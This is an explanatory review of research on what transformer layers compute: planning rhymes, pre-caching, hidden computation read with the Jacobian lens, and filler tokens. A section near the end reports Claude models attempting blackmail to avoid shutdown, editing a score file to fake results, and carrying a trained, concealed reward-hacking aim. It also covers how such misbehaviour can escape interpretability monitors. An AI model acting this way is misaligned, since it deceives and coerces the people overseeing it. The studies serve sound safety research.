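The formula for α is meant to weaken a layer more when the reversal is stronger. But at the setting that performed best, α stays between 0.497 and 0.5 however strong the reversal is, so in practice the method halves what each flagged layer adds.

The gains are small. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3 8B improved from 39.7% to 41.7% when it had to pick the single true answer. Its GSM8K score rose from 54.9% to 55.4%. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 65.3% to 65.4%, and Llama 2's fell slightly. These MMLU results would be expected if the model's state holds little unused knowledge about such questions.

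Even the two-point gain on TruthfulQA is uncertain. Li and colleagues tried several settings on that same test and reported the best, while the others scored between 39.9% and 41.1%. They also list the unmodified model's score as 39.7% in one place and 27.7% in another. A gain this small is weak support for their conclusion that deep layers are a primary source of false statements. A reversal in later layers can also be an improvement. Layer 4 of the toy model undoes much of layer 3's change by lowering Canberra's probability from 91% to 69%, which would be an improvement if the model had been overconfident.

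## Can the remaining layers help with later words?

Early-exit tests mostly measure how late layers affect the word being predicted. In Wei and colleagues' test, for example, later tokens still had access to whatever the late layers had stored, so a layer that only prepared later words would have appeared unnecessary. The architecture allows late layers to help with later words, but gives them few opportunities to do so.

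### What later tokens can read

Suppose again that "Canberra" settles at layer 50 of 80, at the position of the question mark. Every layer computes its keys and values from the state that enters it, so what layer 50 adds first appears in the keys and values of layer 51. A later token can therefore use that addition only in its own layer 51 or above. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) gives the general rule that layer l can draw on what layer l′ produced at an earlier position only if l′ < l.

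| Layer that writes a result | First layer where later tokens can read it | Layers left from there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 70 |
| 50 | 51 | 30 |
| 65 | 66 | 15 |
| 79 | 80 | 1 |
| 80 | none | 0 |

Layer 80's output is used only to compute the logits, so it can affect later tokens only through the token the software picks. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, that choice carries at most 17 bits, whereas the output consists of 8,192 numbers.

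The same rule limits chains of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Each step has to happen at least one layer above the previous step, whether at the same position or a later one. A chain that starts from the settled answer at layer 50 can use layers 51 to 80, so it can have at most 30 layers in sequence. Adding a thousand tokens allows more work in parallel, because each new position runs its own 30 layers and can work on a different part of the problem, but it doesn't lengthen the chain.

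Work that doesn't need the late result can start in earlier layers. At the next position, the model could start working out Australia's population at layer 1, because that needs only words already in the text. Once "Canberra" is in the text, anything that needs only that word can use all 80 layers. The 30-layer limit applies to information that is in the state but not in the word, such as how close the second choice came or an idea for the end of the sentence.

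Models do seem to run into this limit. Asked for the capital of the country whose largest city is Sydney, a model might identify the country only at layer 65, above the layers that could have looked up the capital. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites an experiment on such two-step questions. When the first step finished too late, moving its result back to an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes a similar problem with keeping track of something that changes as the text goes on. If each update depends on the last, the record of it moves to a higher layer every time, until the layers run out. (Some kinds of update can be merged, and those need far fewer layers.)

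Several new designs let later tokens use results from the deeper layers of earlier tokens. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), each layer also receives the previous position's results from the same layer and every deeper one. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) combines the top layer's state with the embedding of the chosen token, and the resulting models perform like standard ones trained on substantially more data. The final state evidently contains information later tokens can use, but that information may come from earlier layers rather than the late ones.

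*The Temporal Residual* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. It adds feedback to a model that has already been trained, then trains it further to learn how much each layer should contribute to the state passed forward. The contributions peaked at layer 16 and fell below a tenth of their starting value from layer 20 up, so the top third of the layers added almost nothing. The late layers may have had little to pass on because the model originally learned without feedback.

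### Which layers training rewards for preparing

In pretraining, the loss for a text is the sum of the losses at its positions:

total loss = loss at position 1 + loss at position 2 + … + loss at position n

Training adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers this total. What layer 50 writes at position 10 affects the prediction there and, through attention in layers 51 to 80, the predictions at positions 11, 12 and so on. Training can therefore reward layer 50 for helping later tokens, even at some cost to the current one. What layer 80 writes at position 10 affects only the loss at position 10, so training gives it no reason to prepare anything. Layer 79 does get a signal from later tokens, but only through a single layer of attention. (Layer 80's key and value matrices also get such a signal, but they work on the state that layer 79 left.)

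The choice of token doesn't provide the missing signal, because in pretraining the model reads the actual text, not its own choices. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) mention a suggestion that this weakens the pressure to plan. If the model predicts "a" before "accountant", the next word it reads is still "an", so it never has to continue from its mistake. They expect more pressure in reinforcement learning, where a model continues from its own words. There, even the last layer can get a signal about later words, because its output influences which token the text continues from.

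### Preparation or by-product

An earlier token's state can help predict later words even if the model computed it only to predict the next one. For example, if a model infers that a sentence is about Australia in order to predict the next word, that information will probably help predict the tenth word too. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The rival hypothesis, pre-caching, is that the model computes something at one token because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the next word.

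"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether models compute information specifically to help with later tokens, which it calls pre-caching, or whether later tokens only reuse information computed for the current prediction. It compares ordinary models with models trained "myopically". A myopic model can still read the states at earlier positions, but training blocks the gradient from a later token's loss to those states. Each position is therefore trained only to improve its own prediction, and any benefit to later tokens is a by-product. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

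Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should matter. At each position n, the model sees a random number x and a switch z that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the model must output x. If it is on, the model must output a sum over the ten previous numbers:

y_n = sin(10·x_{n−1}) + sin(10·x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10·x_{n−10})

A two-layer transformer can do this by computing the sine of each position's number in layer 1 and collecting ten of those sines in layer 2. The sine doesn't help with the current output, so myopic training doesn't encourage a model to compute it in advance. A myopic model would have to read ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once in layer 2.

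| Chance that the switch is on | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The losses are divided by the chance that the switch is on, and a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26. Ordinary models learned the task well, while myopic ones barely learned it. Even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the sines were never needed, the ordinary model computed them in advance. Probes found each position's own sine in its state after layer 1, and the sines of the previous ten positions after layer 2. The model had to compute the sines in advance in layer 1 because later tokens can't access layer 2's output.

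On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not read earlier positions. The myopic model thus got about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions from by-products alone. It beat the ordinary model on the first few tokens of a passage, where there is little earlier computation to use, but did worse after that.

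They also measured how much preparing for later words reduces an ordinary model's accuracy on the current word. They trained another model only to make the current prediction, using earlier states from a frozen ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing reduces the ordinary model's accuracy only slightly, if at all.

The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. However, they fine-tuned these models myopically after ordinary pretraining. Part of the gap could come from disrupting what the larger models had already learned, and might not appear if they had been trained myopically from the start.

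### Features that look useless

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing, for why models compute information that doesn't help with the next token. A model uses the same weights at every position. If it learns to compute something because that helps at one position, it will often compute it at others too, whether or not anything there uses it.

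Rofin and colleagues tested this on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes can read the contents of some squares from the model's state even when those squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The researchers retrained the model and split each update into the part that came from predicting the next move, the part that came from predicting later moves through that state, and the part that came from shared weights. For squares that didn't matter yet, predicting the next move contributed nothing measurable to the learning. Predicting later moves contributed some, and shared weights apparently contributed more. Finding an unneeded feature in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that it is there to help with later predictions.

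In very small models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than in GPT-2. How much pre-caching helps must therefore depend on the training data and set-up, not just on model size. Probes for grammar, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, worked about equally well with and without myopic training, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. A feature that tracks how far along the story is did partly depend on pre-caching.

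Retraining a larger model this way would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B they removed one feature at a time and compared the effects on the output:

Q = total change in predictions for later tokens / change in the prediction for the next token

A high Q means that a feature mostly helps with later tokens. Features with very high or very low Q were disproportionately related to code and other formal text, where, for example, an opening bracket may matter many tokens later.

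Rofin and colleagues then trained a simple map to predict tokens further ahead from the current state, and checked which features it relied on. At every distance they tested, it relied less on features with a high Q than on those used for the present token. So a researcher can often read upcoming words from a state mainly because the features needed now also carry information about what comes next. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis as an explanation for look-ahead, but it doesn't rule out pre-caching, because a feature can help later tokens without identifying any particular one, as a record of open brackets does.

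The same caution applies to other studies that predict later output from a model's state. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that probes on a model's representations of the prompt could predict properties of the whole response, including its length and final answer, which they describe as planning. Hanna and Ameisen disagree. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, the next numbers are so predictable that a probe could read several of them ahead even though the model plans nothing.

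### Planning a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter test, under which a model plans only if its state represents a later word and that representation causes the model both to write the word and to write something suitable before it. Their simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by "an accountant". Among the Qwen3 models they analysed internally, only the one with 14 billion parameters reliably chose "an" when it was correct. When they switched off the features for "accountant", that model chose "an" less often.

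This is planning by their definition, but it doesn't require pre-caching. The model needs "accountant" to get the next word right, so training rewards the feature directly. Rhyme is a better test of pre-caching because the first word of a line usually depends little on the last word.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiment that started this line of work, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2025. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second. The researchers had split the model's state into features that each tend to represent one concept. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the middle of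 the line.

Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that injecting a different word at the line break made that word appear in the new line in 70% of 25 poems, and that the same change at other positions had no effect. But the Anthropic team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some plans.

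Jacopin tried to replicate the result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one Gemma example, injecting the feature for "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to 46% at one position and had no effect at the 31 others. Jacopin first presented this position as the same kind of planning site. According to a July 2026 correction, it is the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyming word, and the line break has no causal effect in these models. The experiment replicates the sensitivity to a single position, but it isn't evidence of planning a line ahead, because injecting a word's feature just before the model picks that word could raise its probability without any plan.

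### Where the plan sits

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) identified the layers, as well as the positions, that control the rhyme. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the state at one layer and position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. If the second line then rhymed with "fear", that state had controlled the rhyme.

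In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, control of the rhyme moved from the rhyming word to the line break. Swapping the state at the rhyming word changed the rhyme in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Swapping the state at the line break became effective at about the same depth and changed the rhyme in 63% of attempts at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying from the word to the line break. The 63% is a rough figure because the test used only five pairs of lines, but the shift appeared consistently across them.

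None of the other models they tested did this, including Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3 models up to 70 billion. In the largest of these, probes could read the rhyme at the line break, but swapping the state there had almost no effect. Instead, these models took the rhyme directly from the rhyming word.

Maar and colleagues found much the same in 23 open models. Shifting a model's state from one rhyme towards another at the rhyming word worked in every model, typically in lower layers. At the line break, the same shift had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in middle layers. In the examples they traced in Gemma 2 9B, fairly late layers used the planned rhyme to choose the current word. Two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 of 42 carried the rhyme to the words of the second line, and feed-forward networks in layers 30 to 39 turned it into word choices.

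The studies differ on how early models start writing towards the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen changed the planned rhyme in Qwen3 and found that the new line generally suited the new rhyme no better than the old line did. Models may mostly adjust the last few words, which would explain both results. The two heads in Gemma 2 9B usually mattered towards the end of the line, and Hanna and Ameisen found occasional features that set up short phrases such as "in the night".

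Whether the plan sits in the remaining layers depends on when the model settles the first word of the second line. Layer 33 of 62 is just past the middle, and in most of the models Hu studied, the typical token settled much later than that. If Gemma 3 27B is similar, it has the rhyme in place at the line break well before it settles the next word. But a second line often opens with a common word like "and", and common words can settle very early. If the first word does settle early, the middle layers that store the rhyme would count as remaining layers. Reading the next word layer by layer at the line break, alongside Ma and Rui's swaps, could show which is true.

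The evidence suggests that the middle layers help with later words more than the last layers do. *Future Lens* (2023) found that the next token is easiest to read from the last layer, while the tokens after it are easiest to read from middle layers. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that skipping most layers in the second half of the network hardly affects later tokens.

Schuster and colleagues came closest to testing the remaining layers directly. Their oracle filled the cache with copies of the exit layer's state, so later tokens lost only what the skipped layers would have added. The summaries were still almost as good as the full model's. But they had trained the model for early exit, which may have made its late layers contribute less than usual. The same test on an ordinary model would show more clearly how much later words depend on the remaining layers.

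## Can a model think about one thing while writing another?

A forward pass can hold content that, unlike a planned rhyme, never appears in the text. The most direct evidence comes from prompting models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something else.

What such an experiment shows depends on whether the model only holds the content or computes with it. Holding a concept only requires a pattern for it in the model's state, which attention can copy from an earlier word. Computing requires the model to use one result to produce the next, as in squaring 3 and then subtracting 2. It also matters whether the prompt asked for the hidden work, because a model that can do it on request may never do it unprompted. Someone who checks a model by reading its text most needs to know about unprompted work.

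### Aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked nine of Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence and nothing else while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version, Lindsey asked them not to think about the word.

To find the word in the state, Lindsey first needed to know what pattern it makes there. The model received the request "Tell me about aquariums", and Lindsey recorded the state just before the reply, then subtracted the average state for the same request with other words:

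concept vector = state for "aquariums" − average state for other words

The subtraction removes what all the requests have in common. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the state at each token of the copied sentence, in layers throughout the network. Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline.

In all the models, the word's representation was above baseline when the prompt said to think about the word. It was weaker when the prompt said not to, but in most models still above baseline. Its strength varied from token to token with no obvious pattern. The difference between the two prompts typically appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. In the Claude 3 models, the representation was still above baseline at the final layer, where it could make the model more likely to write the word. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, it had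 returned to baseline by that layer, so it had practically no effect on the output.

The similarity could have fallen without the last layers erasing the word. Suppose the state has length 10, and the concept contributes a component of length 3 that is perpendicular to the rest. The similarity is 0.3. If later layers lengthen the state to 30 by strengthening the next token, the similarity drops to 0.1, although the concept's contribution hasn't changed. Lindsey similarly suggests that more capable models may simply be more confident about the next token.

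The experiment shows that models can hold a concept when instructed to. It doesn't show that they compute anything with it, and Lindsey didn't test whether the held word affected anything. The mechanism could be simple. Some attention heads probably carry earlier words forward fairly indiscriminately, which would bring "aquariums" to every later position. That wouldn't explain why the instruction has an effect, but perhaps the instruction marks the word in a way that makes heads attend to it more. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. But it made little or no difference whether the prompt said "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums".

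### The Jacobian lens

Lindsey's method can only look for a word the researcher has already chosen. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic use a method that ranks the whole vocabulary, the Jacobian lens. It rests on a measurement of how a small change to the state at one layer would change the final state, at the same position or a later one. The team made this measurement on 1,000 passages of text and averaged the results:

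J_ℓ = average of (change in final state at position t′ / change in state at layer ℓ and position t), for t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens at layer ℓ = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

J_ℓ is a matrix, because every number in the middle state can affect every number in the final one. If J_ℓ left the state unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens. Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens converts coordinates between layers, but it counts effects on later words as well as the next one. Averaging keeps general tendencies and reduces one-off effects. If pushing the state in some direction raises the score of "orange" by 3 in one passage and by 0 in two others, the lens counts the effect as 1. The resulting list contains words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

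The lens assigns one direction in the state to every token in the vocabulary, and typically only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The team uses the name "J-space" for the set of states made by adding positive amounts of that many directions. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *A global workspace in language models* points out that, despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace, because adding two such states can require up to 50 directions. The J-space part never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the state.

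In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives meaningful readings from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. In an 80-layer model with the same proportions, that would be layers 30 to 74. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and in the last few layers the lens just shows the next token.

### Arithmetic behind a copied sentence

Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the top word was "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the next piece of the sentence, in the final layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readings at the same token went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successively later layers, and finally to "edly".

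The fruit is another case of holding a concept on instruction. The arithmetic goes further, because neither "nine" nor "seven" is in the prompt or the output, and the readings show them in the order the calculation needs. But the team only took readings and did not replace "nine" with another number during the copying to see whether "seven" would change. The result therefore suggests a two-step computation but doesn't prove that the second step used the result of the first.

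The target almost never appeared in the readings when it wasn't mentioned. When it was mentioned without any instruction, it appeared nearly as often as when the model was told to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the target made little difference compared with only mentioning it, but calling it irrelevant to the task made it appear less often. Much of what looks like deliberate thinking may therefore be an after-effect of reading the word.

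Results were worse on harder tasks. When Opus 4.5 was asked to silently count the characters in each line of a text, between 14% and 56% of the top-ranked numbers were correct, depending on the prompt's wording.

Doing a calculation also seems to leave the model less room for other content than keeping a concept in mind does. When the model had to keep both citrus fruits and farm animals in mind, the two appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. At tokens where one was among the top ten words, the other was too in 46% of cases, compared with a chance baseline of 53%, which the team got by pairing readings from separate prompts. With citrus fruits and a calculation, the figure was 9%, compared with a baseline of 29%, so the fruit and the result mostly appeared at different tokens. The result reached the top five words somewhere in the sentence in 95% of trials when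 the calculation was the only task, and in 72% when the model also had to keep a concept in mind.

These results don't show where the hidden content appears relative to the point where the copied word is settled. The team didn't measure that point, and the Jacobian lens is poorly suited to finding it because, at most depths, it predicts the model's next token worse than even the logit lens. The hidden content and the next word are clearly present in the same forward pass, but the last few layers appear to be mostly about the next word.

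### Swapping one word for another

Gurnee and colleagues used a different kind of prompt to test whether the model uses what the lens finds. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without naming it. The team measured how much of the state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts at every position and left everything else unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

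Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken concepts, such as the animals, took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. If the "spider" direction contained a little of "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

Unspoken concepts influence answers mostly through the J-space part of the state, even though that part is small. The team located these concepts without using the lens, then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part redirected 61% of answers, while swapping the much larger remainder redirected 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when the team prevented the swap from altering the J-space in later layers.

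Opus 4.5 can also work through longer chains of steps in one forward pass. When it completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21, 42 and 49 ranked first one after another. Changing 21 altered the answer only at about 71% of the model's depth, changing 42 only at about 79%, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this kind of step-by-step work in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and did not find it. The steps in Opus 4.5 still happen before the answer is settled, because 49 ranks first only near the end.

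These swaps show that the model thought of a spider and of 21 without being told to, but it needed each of them for the very next word. The copying experiments involve content unrelated to the next word, but they only read the model's state without changing it. Neither set of experiments therefore tests what happens when such unrelated content is changed.

A test of implanted concepts comes closest to showing a model thinking about one thing while writing another. Researchers told the model that someone might have placed a thought in its state, and added the direction for "lightning" while it read the prompt. The model didn't mention lightning until the point in its reply where it had to name the thought, and across many concepts it named the right one in most trials. So content can stay in the cache without disturbing the words in between and still be available later, though in this test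 the researchers had put the content there.

### Is it a workspace?

The paper's title refers to a theory of the brain in which information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that many processes can read. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see several close similarities between the J-space and the brain's workspace. They also discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests.

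Erik Hoel is more critical. In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he calls the claim unfalsifiable and trivial because the definition leaves out most of the theory's requirements, except those that naturally go along with being able to report something. The spider result doesn't depend on that dispute, but Hoel's other objection bears on it more directly. The logit lens, a much older and simpler method, already captures much of the same structure, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, which would make the J-space less of a discovery than its name implies. The new lens does seem to find directions that affect the model more, since swaps along them changed answers substantially more often than swaps along the logit lens's directions.

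Some evidence for the lower boundary also comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on any lens. The team gave the model a blend of two countries' embeddings in place of a country's name. In early layers the state reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model it was close to one country or the other.

Most of this work comes from Anthropic and concerns its own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

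### Thoughts that nobody asked for

The best evidence of unprompted content comes from safety tests. In one, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's state contained "fake" and "fictional", along with "leverage" and "threat", before it had written anything. When they removed the directions for words suggesting an artificial test, the share of responses whose written reasoning called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

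So the model had an unprompted suspicion that affected what it did, but the suspicion was hardly secret, because the unmodified model usually wrote it down. A case from testing Opus 4.6 is closer to hidden content. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the readings as it typed the false values.

Unprompted content can also be unrelated to the conversation. The team examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared internally at the start of its replies, even for neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without this training. The logit lens found neither word.

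In all of these examples, the model holds a concept. "Leverage" and "threat" would appear if the model were working out a plan, but they might also appear if it had only understood the emails. None of the examples shows a model doing several steps of unprompted, unrelated reasoning while it writes something else.

### What an outside reader can recover

On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, the Jacobian lens found that step more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. The tuned lens almost never found the step on two of the sets.

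Error rates are harder to measure because nobody has an independent record of what a model was "thinking". Gurnee and colleagues compared a simple score for awareness of being tested with the output of another tool, which turns a model's internal states into written descriptions. A randomly chosen position that the tool flagged has a higher score than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time. But the tool flagged only 198 of roughly 94,000 positions, so a score threshold that wrongly picked out just 5% of the rest would produce about 4,700 false alarms and at most 198 hits.

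In another test, an AI agent used either the Jacobian lens or the written descriptions to judge 18 claims about what a model had represented in six transcripts. The agent did about as well with the lens as with the descriptions on four transcripts. On the other two it did much worse with the lens, scoring 4.5 and 6.0 out of ten, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 with the descriptions. The comparison favours the descriptions because the researchers had used them to establish the correct answers.

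Some lens readings are hard to interpret. One LessWrong commenter asked an open model a question and saw "yes" at layers 45 to 52, but most layers also contained words of denial. The lens shows only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". It also doesn't show how words like "spider", "legs" and "eight" are related, and a plan consists largely of such relations.

A word in the readings may also play no part in what the model is doing. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish after that word was swapped for "French". The same swap did change the model's answer when it had to name the language.

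A model can also compute something that doesn't appear in the readings. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping the directions that represent numbers didn't move the line breaks. Numbers appeared only when a question required the count, and then the swap changed the reported length from 46 to 65. The absence of something from the readings is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't computing it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misbehaviour could likewise become so well practised that it no longer passes through the J-space.

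## Do meaningless extra tokens give a model room to compute?

Researchers can also find signs of hidden computation in a model's score, without reading its internal state. Suppose a model has to answer maths problems immediately, without written reasoning, and gets more of them right when a row of dots separates the question from the answer. The dots carry no information about the problem, so either the model does useful work while it processes them, or their presence changes how it processes everything else. Researchers call such dots filler tokens, and they have also used counting, the alphabet and lists of animals as filler.

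### What a dot adds

A transformer processes a dot like any other token. The dot's state passes through every layer, takes in information from the question through attention, and adds keys and values to the cache. Ten dots in an 80-layer model therefore add 80 layers of computation at each of ten positions, and the position that produces the answer can attend to all ten.

Extra tokens, such as a row of dots, could help with work that splits into independent parts. To multiply two four-digit numbers, for instance, a model could compute the 16 products of single digits at different dots and combine them at the answer. Without the dots, it could compute them only at the last few positions of the prompt, because earlier positions don't have access to the whole question.

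The extra columns make the computation wider but leave its longest chain at 80 layers, because later positions can use a layer's result only in higher layers. Written reasoning does lengthen the chain, since it feeds results back in as tokens, whereas a dot is the same whatever the model has computed. (Dots are also cheaper, because the software can process them all at once instead of generating them one by one.)

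Filler tokens are directly relevant to what layers do beyond predicting the next word. The token after a dot is usually another dot, which is easy to predict from the pattern. Any work the model does on the question at that position can't be a by-product of this prediction, as it can be in ordinary text, and is useful only for later tokens.

### Three entries that add up to zero

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built a task that suits wide, shallow computation. The model receives a list of entries, each a short row of digits, and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three entries do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

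A list of 12 entries contains 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs, so a model can search for a triple that sums to zero by using one dot for each pair. In one layer, each dot adds up its pair. In the next, it checks whether a third entry brings the total to zero. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found such an entry.

The researchers trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on 10 million examples. With 6 entries, the models learned the task with or without dots. With 12 entries, they reached 100% accuracy with dots but only 66% without, which is close to guessing on this data. The models without dots did worse despite making five times as many passes through the training examples.

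To check that a model trained with 184 dots was using them to compute, the team retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them. That fits the shortcut, because the model had roughly two dots for every pair, so 60% is about one per pair. On a simpler version of the task that models can solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough.

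In another task, the model had to count the pairs in a list that add up to zero, but a shift had disguised every digit. Only the last token of the question identified the shift, so the model couldn't start working on the entries while reading them. A long document followed by a question poses the same difficulty. The filler was the disguised list repeated with dots in between. The best of five runs scored 93.6% with filler, 78.7% without it, and 95.1% with written reasoning.

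These models needed particular training. Half of their examples contained written reasoning that listed the sum of every pair, and the other half had dots in its place. Each pair's sum is independent of the others, so a model can spread the same steps across dots. Models trained on dots alone reached about 71% accuracy, no better than models with no dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do when people solve problems. In eight of nine such runs, the model failed to use the dots, and in the ninth it seems to have solved the task mostly without them.

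### Which problems can benefit

The task with three entries is hard for a transformer because it has to consider all three together. It asks whether there is an entry x, an entry y and an entry z that add up to zero. Stated formally, this takes three nested "there is" phrases, one for each entry. The number of nested "there is" or "for all" phrases is the problem's quantifier depth, and Pfau and colleagues argue that filler helps when this depth is greater than two. For a list of n entries and a quantifier depth of k, about n^k dots are enough, because each dot can check one combination of entries.

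Filler has a theoretical limit too. If the number of dots grows no faster than some power of the input length, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve these problems using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) later proved that transformers with this much filler can solve every problem in the class. Theorists believe the problems outside it include finding out whether a path connects two points in a network and working out the result of a long series of reorderings. A long enough chain of thought can solve both.

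*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) likewise describes the benefit as wider parallel computation that is still less powerful than written reasoning. All these theorems concern problems that grow while the number of layers stays fixed. They don't predict how much the dots would help a model with dozens of layers on a four-step problem, or whether the model would learn to use them in training.

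### Newer models gain without special training

For some time it seemed that ordinary training would not teach models to use meaningless extra tokens. Pfau and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when answering immediately. Goyal and colleagues were the first to show an advantage, according to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. They pretrained a model to use up to 50 special pause tokens before responding.

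Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that many newer models benefit from filler tokens without such training. The main test used 907 mostly easy competition maths problems. The prompt gave ten solved examples and required an immediate answer, with counting from 1 to 300 as the filler. The filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. The model also improved on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, where the filler was counting to 100.

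| Model | Competition problems, without → with filler | Arithmetic, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% → 51.0% | 46.8% → 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% → 44.0% | 44.0% → 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% → 46.1% | 43.2% → 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% → 53.3% | 53.2% → 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% → 29.1% | 25.0% → 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% → 20.8% | 15.8% → 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% → 30.4% | 16.7% → 18.0% |
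| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% → 32.7% | 16.2% → 15.0% |

Filler raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems only about an eighth as much as written reasoning did, which brought it to 90.6%. More filler wasn't always better. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 did best with counting to 100 and fell back to 55.5% with counting to 1,000.

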